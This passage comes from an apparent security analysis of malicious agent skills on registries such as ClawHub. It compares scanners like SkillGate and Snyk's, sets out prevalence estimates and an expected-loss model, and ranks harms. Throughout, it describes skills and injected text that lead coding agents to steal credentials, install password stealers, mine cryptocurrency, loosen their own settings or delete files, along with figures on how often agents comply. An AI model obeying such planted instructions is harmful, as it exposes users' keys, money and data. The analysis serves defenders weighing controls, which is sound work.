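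Existing tools for related problems weren't good substitutes. GuardDog, which Datadog built to detect malicious packages, found 15.4% of the malicious skills. One prompt injection detector flagged every skill in the collection, including the harmless ones. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't solve the problem either. When an alert from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that found nearly all the attacks also flagged most harmless skills. Requiring both tools to agree kept false alarms low for some pairs, but those pairs missed nearly all the attacks.

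### Why most alerts can be false

Even a scanner that misses very little can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Sentry's scanner would find about 157 of the 160 malicious skills. It would also flag 23.4% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 23,400:

157 ÷ (157 + 23,400) ≈ 0.7%

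Only about one alert in 150 would be correct. If each review took ten minutes, a reviewer would need 25 hours on average to find one malicious skill.

Now suppose 11.9% of the skills are malicious, as in Koi's early audit of ClawHub. The same scanner would find about 11,700 malicious skills and flag about 20,600 harmless ones, so 36% of its alerts would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for other scanners.

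| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 | Correct alerts if 0.16% are malicious | Correct alerts if 11.9% are malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 | 1 in 150 | 36% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 1 in 250 | 25% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 1 in 110 | 43% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 1 in 46 | 65% |
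| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 1 in 4 | 97% |

A clean result from Sentry's scanner is more informative than an alert. At the lower rate, only about one in 30,000 of the skills it passed would be malicious. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble those in the benchmark, but an attacker could test a skill against the scanner before publishing it. It also assumes that the scanner flags ordinary skills as often as popular ones, which may not be true.

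*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner with fewer false alarms, which should make it easier to use. Some of the researchers who ran the compliance study with Transurban built it. The scanner first searches a skill for 530 suspicious patterns. About two-thirds of the files they tested matched none and passed immediately. For the others, a language model reads the text around each match and decides whether it is malicious. The whole scan takes 0.8 seconds per skill on average.

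SkillGate found 76.9% of 150 malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless ones. The two comparison tools flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the harmless skills. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, about one in ten of SkillGate's alerts would be correct, which is far more manageable than one in 150. However, SkillGate missed nearly a quarter of the malicious skills.

Yang and colleagues designed SkillGate to defend against attackers who don't know it is in use, and tested it on attacks that researchers had made by hand. The installation check also collects only a skill's Markdown files, so it may miss an attack in a separate script.

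The scores of Cisco's scanner, one of the comparison tools, depended heavily on the test. With a language model, it found 92.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 36.6% of the harmless ones. In the SkillGate study, it found 18% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.73% of the harmless ones. The results differ partly because the SkillGate study counted only the scanner's most severe warnings and used different attacks.

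Some companies may not want to send private skills to an outside model. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs small models on the company's own computers. One step works out what a skill should need for its stated purpose, and another compares this with what the skill does. For example, network access would be normal for a skill that deploys websites but unexpected in one that formats documents. The scanner's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.807 on a set that included malicious skills from real registries. Each scan took 19 to 29 seconds.

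### What fixing a version guarantees

A scan covers only the text that exists when it runs. The copied Paperclip skills were harmless when they first appeared, so even a perfect scanner would have passed them then. An automatic update can replace a file the user has checked with one that nobody has checked.

Users can prevent this by locking the installation to the version they reviewed, which is called pinning. Git identifies each saved version of a project by a hash. If the installer checks the hash, the user gets exactly the same files every time.

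Pinning a skill ensures that its files haven't changed, but not that they are safe. It doesn't cover anything outside those files, so a pinned skill can still send the agent to a web page that the attacker edits later, or have it install a package whose version isn't fixed.

The guarantee from pinning a plugin version also depends on the installer. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in which four coding agents accepted a pinned version without checking that the code matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

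Pinning has a drawback too, because it also blocks security fixes. Someone has to review each update before adopting it, though comparing the changed lines is quicker than rereading the whole skill.

### Which control stops which harm

Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. SkillGate missed 23% of attacks in its test, and auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of attempts to send data out. About 1.3% of attacks would get past both if those misses were unrelated, but the share could be higher because both rely on a language model's judgement and the same disguise might fool both. A sandbox is a better complement to either, because an attack's wording can't change which sites the sandbox allows.

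The table assumes that the user has turned each control on. For machine-wide antivirus software, tamper protection matters more than any of them.

| Control | Theft | Cryptomining | Disabling protections | Deletion and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each command | Stops uploads the person recognises as harmful | Stops a miner the person recognises | Stops obvious changes; "troubleshooting" may pass | Stops obvious deletions; "cleanup" may pass |
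| A second model approves commands | Stops most obvious uploads; may miss one inside a script | Can stop the agent from running a downloaded miner | Stops most direct changes to the agent's settings | Stops many deletions, unless it thinks the user agreed |
| Limits on writing files | Little effect, since theft only needs reading | Little effect, since a miner can run from the project folder | Protects the agent's settings from sandboxed commands | Protects files outside the project |
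| Limits on the network | Stops uploads, except to permitted sites | Stops downloads and contact with the pool | Little effect on local settings | Protects remote databases, except at permitted sites |
| Credential isolation | Protects the listed keys, but not source code | Protects cloud accounts, but not the local processor | Little effect on local settings | Protects remote systems, but not local files |
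| Scanner before installation | Finds known password stealers well; results vary for direct theft | Can find a miner in the package | Can find suspicious instructions or scripts | Can find suspicious instructions or scripts |
| Fixed version | Stops a later update from adding theft | Stops a later update from adding a miner | Stops a later update from adding such a change | Stops a later update from adding a destructive command |

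## Which harms are realistic, and on which machines

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to 17%, depending on the registry, the date and what the researchers counted. A user's risk also depends on what the agent does with a malicious file and what the machine can reach.

### How common malicious skills are

The highest estimates describe ClawHub in its first few weeks, around the time of ClawHavoc. The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42. Koi counted 341 malicious skills out of 2,857 (11.9%) at the start of February 2026. By 16 February it had found 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to 7.7%.

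A few attackers could dominate a small registry because publishing had few requirements. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. It also reports that Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to one account. That total is hard to reconcile with Koi's lower total eleven days later. Antiy may have included deleted skills or counted several versions of the same skill. Nobody can calculate the percentage of skills that were malicious without knowing how many Antiy examined.

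Liu and colleagues found far fewer malicious skills, 157 of 98,380, in January 2026. They searched two other registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and counted a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it.

Even that low figure may be too high. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 157 skills again and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and placed the other 28 in between, because the author's intent was unclear or the skill was risky but not hostile. Liu and colleagues had cited the removal of all 157 as independent confirmation, but a registry might well remove a reported skill as a precaution.

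The second review also shows that counting copies greatly overstates the variety of attacks. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 193 had different contents, and the reviewers confirmed 148 of those. Copies still matter to users, because each one is another chance to install the attack.

By June 2026, ClawHub had grown to 65,175 listings and had been using VirusTotal to screen them for several months. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that VirusTotal labelled 210 skills malicious, or about 0.3%, and another 4,643 suspicious. The count of 210 may be too high or too low, because VirusTotal can flag harmless skills and miss malicious ones. For example, Unit 42 found that omnicogg, a skill that delivered Atomic Stealer, was still available with a clean VirusTotal verdict in mid-May, two months after JFrog had exposed it.

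| Who counted | Where and when | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Skills that Koi checked and judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub, 3 February | Flagged skills that a person had time to confirm | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Antiy | ClawHub, by 5 February | Skills linked to twelve accounts | 1,184, total unknown |
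| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | As before | 824 of over 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January | Harmful behaviour when run, confirmed by two people | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | The same 157 skills, reviewed again | Clear intent to harm the user | 95 of 98,380 (0.10%) |
| VirusTotal | ClawHub, June | VirusTotal's "malicious" label | 210 of about 62,000 (0.3%) |

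### Snyk's ToxicSkills audit

Snyk and Koi examined nearly the same registry within days of each other, yet Koi's total was more than four times Snyk's. Snyk's scanner used language models and fixed rules to look for hidden instructions, malicious code, suspicious downloads and lesser problems such as careless handling of passwords. People then checked as many flagged skills as they had time for.

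The scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's 11.9%. ClawHavoc depended on such downloads, so Snyk's reviewers probably hadn't reached many of the skills Koi counted. The two companies may not have disagreed much about what was malicious.

The audit, which Snyk (2026) called ToxicSkills, found some kind of security problem in 1,467 skills (36.8%). The problem could be as minor as reading web pages that a stranger might have edited. The scanner found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, and the reviewers confirmed 76 malicious skills. The headline of Snyk's announcement wrongly reported prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads.

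Snyk also told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. This would be true only if people chose skills at random. The scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, and Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. The skills people install are therefore probably safer than the typical listed skill, though popularity doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because attackers can inflate download counts.

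The audit is also weak evidence of how many attacks the scanner misses. Snyk reports that its most serious checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but reviewers picked those skills from the ones the scanner had already flagged.

### Why flaws are not attacks

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and reported that 26% contained a flaw, a figure that is often repeated. They counted deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous, and they acknowledge that their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. A skill could count as flawed just because it didn't specify the exact version of a package it used. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate testing tools do many of the things attackers do.

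The researchers rated 5.2% of the skills as strongly suggesting malicious intent. A month later, a partly overlapping team searched the same two registries, ran the suspicious skills and confirmed 0.16% as malicious. That is about a thirtieth of the earlier figure, so a suspicious pattern proves little by itself.

Registries' own warnings are just as poor a guide to the number of attacks. *Red Skills or Blue Skills* (2026) found that ClawHub's signals labelled more than 30% of 26,502 skills suspicious or malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues report that one of ClawHub's current scanners, made by NVIDIA, advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has examined.

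An honest author's mistake can help an attacker, but usually only if the agent passes hostile text to the faulty code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers such mistakes in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. About half of the skills whose outside packages could be checked used a version with a known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of those skills.

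### From a malicious file to an expected loss

The share of malicious skills is only the start of a risk estimate. An attack also has to get through the later steps, and the size of the loss depends on the machine:

expected yearly loss = chance that a hostile file arrives × chance that the agent loads it × chance that the agent complies × chance that no control blocks the command × chance that the command works × loss

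Each probability assumes that the attack has passed the previous step, which matters because the steps are related. An instruction plausible enough for the agent to follow may also get past the person or model reviewing the command, so a control's average success rate can overstate the protection it gives.

The example calculation below compares three setups. The open laptop holds live cloud credentials and runs an agent that skips approval prompts. The guarded laptop holds the same credentials, but its agent asks for approval and runs commands in a sandbox. The container is disposable, holds no secrets and has no open network access. The calculation covers only skills, because nobody has good figures for how often hostile files arrive in copied repositories or the Downloads folder.

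| Input | Open laptop | Guarded laptop | Container | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A malicious skill arrives during the year | 6% | 6% | 6% | 20 new skills a year (assumption), 0.3% of them malicious (ClawHub, June) |
| The agent loads it | 80% | 80% | 80% | Assumption |
| The agent complies | 50% | 50% | 50% | Rounded from a test by Li and colleagues |
| No control blocks the command | 90% | 22% | 10% | Assumptions, partly based on Anthropic's approval study |
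| The command works | 70% | 70% | 70% | Assumption |
| **Chance of harm in a year** | **1.5%** | **0.37%** | **0.17%** | Product of the rows above |
| Loss if it happens | $20,000 | $20,000 | $50 | Assumption |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$300** | **$74** | **$0.08** | Chance of harm × loss |

The compliance figure comes from a test that only partly matches an attack by a malicious skill. Li and colleagues used a live agent to run 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for flaws, and the agent executed the attacker's payload in 48.5% of them. This is better evidence than a declared intent, because the payload ran. But the hostile text was in outside content that the agent was processing, not in the skill. In almost all the successful cases, the agent copied that text into a command, and its own shell ran the payload before the skill started. A malicious skill has to persuade the agent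 in a different way.

The 22% for the guarded laptop multiplies two probabilities. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers failed to reject a dangerous command. The table uses an assumed 25% chance that the command then gets past the sandbox's network limit, either through a permitted site or because the user allows a new one. A sandbox that asks a tired user for exceptions is much weaker than one that refuses them. If users allowed new sites as readily as the testers accepted dangerous commands, the expected loss would rise to about $250, nearly as much as on the open laptop. If the sandbox allowed no exceptions and the chance of finding a permitted route were 2%, the loss would fall to about $6.

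The container's figure is 10% because most known malicious skills need to download a program and so could not run there. The rest could still run, but the container would hold little for them to steal or destroy.

The losses behind these averages are very uneven. In a year, about 98 or 99 of every 100 people with the open laptop would lose nothing, and one or two would lose $20,000. A company with 500 such laptops would expect seven or eight successful attacks a year, but they might happen all at once because colleagues tend to install the same skills.

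The estimate for the open laptop may well be too high. It implies about 15,000 victims a year among a million such users, and public reports identify very few. Many thefts probably go unnoticed, but the estimate may also overstate the risk because people tend to choose popular skills and newer models may comply with malicious instructions less often than the table assumes.

### Which input matters most

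The next table changes one input at a time for the open laptop.

| Input | Low value | Expected loss | High value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Loss if the attack works | $100 (assumption) | $1.50 | $1 million (assumption) | $15,000 |
| Compliance | 0.41%, Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests | $2.50 | 96%, Gemini CLI in the Transurban study | $580 |
| Share of skills that are malicious | 0.1%, the second review of Liu and colleagues' skills | $100 | 11.9%, Koi's first count | $4,600 |
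| No control blocks the command | 11%, auto mode's classifier in Anthropic's study | $37 | 100%, no effective control | $340 |
| The command works | 30% (assumption) | $130 | 100% (assumption) | $430 |
| The agent loads the skill | 50% (assumption) | $190 | 100% (assumption) | $380 |

The size of the loss has the largest effect, changing the answer by a factor of 10,000, partly because the assumed range is so wide. The low figure might describe a laptop with good backups and only test keys, and the high figure might describe a company whose live customer database has no separate copy. With a narrower range of $1,000 to $100,000, the loss would change the answer by a factor of 100, and compliance would matter more.

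A model's compliance with malicious instructions changes the loss more than two hundredfold, but users can't do much with that information because a model's published score may not apply to the next attack. They can remove a production key from a laptop today, which reduces the loss whatever the model does.

### Ranking the harms

This table ranks malware delivery and the four harms by how easy they are, how much the attacker gains, how much evidence there is of real attacks and how much damage they can do, with 1 the highest. The order differs by criterion. The ranks are judgements, and they assume a developer's laptop with an agent that can use the shell and the user's files.

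| | Ease for the agent | Profit for the attacker | Evidence from real attacks | Severity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware delivery | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Theft of credentials, code and files | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cryptomining | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Disabling protections | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Deletion, encryption and other destruction | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The gap between what an agent can do and what attackers tend to do is largest for destruction. An agent can delete a folder with one command and no network connection, and the loss can be permanent, but attackers rarely profit from it. Snyk lists the deletion of critical system files among the behaviours it saw in malicious skills, but it doesn't identify anyone who lost files that way.

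Theft ranks high on every scale. Reading and uploading a key takes only slightly more work than deleting it, and gives the attacker something to use or sell. The main obstacle is that theft, unlike destruction, needs a network connection.

Malware delivery is harder for the agent, because the program has to suit the victim's operating system and get past its security checks. Attackers still use it more than any other method, partly because it needs the agent only once. According to Koi, Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, chat logs, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who relied on written instructions alone would have to persuade the agent to collect each of these. Because Atomic Stealer makes its money from theft, malware delivery and theft overlap, and the ranking would be different if every ClawHavoc skill counted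 as theft.

Disabling protections ranks lowest for ease because changing machine-wide antivirus software usually requires more permissions than the agent has. Loosening the agent's own settings is much easier and would rank near the top. There is some evidence that attackers alter the machine itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner flagged changes to system services, startup programs or security settings in 39.5% of the confirmed malicious skills, compared with 7.6% of all ClawHub skills. Those changes include ways to keep a program running, so not all of them weaken a protection.

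Cryptomining ranks above destruction in profitability only because it earns the attacker a few cents a day on a laptop, while destruction earns nothing. A successful ransom would earn far more than years of laptop mining, but few victims have a reason to pay. Mining would rank much higher in severity in a cloud account.

### Do the figures come from people with something to sell?

Security companies produced many of the best-known figures, and they benefit when people are worried. Koi released a skill checker with its ClawHavoc findings, and Snyk promoted its scanner in the announcement with the mistaken headline. An alarming result can also help an academic paper get attention. Many of the compliance figures come from staged tests, in which the researchers chose the attack, the task and the definition of success.

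The second review by Yang, Ying and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, helps to show how large the exaggeration might be. They confirmed as malicious 61% of the skills in one well-known set reported as malicious, and 77% of the distinct skills in another. These corrections are substantial, but they leave well over a hundred different skills that reviewers on separate teams considered malicious.

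The evidence for ClawHavoc is stronger still. Three separate companies, Koi, Trend Micro and Antiy, describe the campaign or the malware it spread. Unit 42 does too, but it is less independent of Koi because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now sells Koi's software. Koi and Unit 42 also published details of the programs and servers that other researchers can check. Unit 42 reports that a server used in the early attacks was still receiving new skill deliveries more than three months after its exposure. Criminals would presumably have abandoned the server if it had never earned them anything, but this is weak evidence of how many people it harmed.

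Some biases make the problem look smaller than it is. Registries delete malicious skills before researchers can collect them, short tests miss delayed attacks, and victims of theft may never learn which file caused it.

The objection therefore applies much more to how often attacks succeed than to whether they exist. No study described here counts the people who lost money or data because an agent followed a malicious skill. Without such a count, the 50% compliance rate and the $20,000 loss in the worked example are better for comparing setups than for predicting what will happen to a particular user.

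### Matching the harm to the machine

The disguises attackers choose suggest whose machines they want to reach. Koi counted 111 ClawHavoc skills that posed as cryptocurrency wallet and trading tools, which attract people with something easy to steal. Another 57 posed as YouTube utilities, which appeal to almost anyone.

| Machine | Most realistic harm | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer with saved passwords and a wallet | A downloaded password stealer | An emptied wallet, which the owner can't recover |
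| Developer's laptop with production credentials | Theft of keys and tokens | Deletion of a live database and its backups |
| Company laptop with managed antivirus software | Theft by the agent itself, through a permitted site | The same as for any laptop with those credentials |
| Build server | Theft of publishing tokens | A malicious release that reaches customers |
| Cloud account with graphics processors | Use of the processors at the owner's expense | A very large bill, or deletion of the company's systems |
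| Disposable container with no secrets | Loss of the agent's recent work | Harmful code that someone later runs elsewhere |

Managed antivirus software is good at catching known password stealers, so an attacker has more reason to have the agent read the keys directly. This changes the attacker's likely method more than the likely goal. The company's protection then depends on its limits on network access and on how few keys the laptop holds.

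A home computer may be at greater risk than its owner expects. Although it has no production database, it often has years of saved passwords, no security team and a user who can approve requests for administrator access. Its files may also be the only copies, so a deletion that a developer could recover from in an afternoon could permanently destroy a family's photographs.
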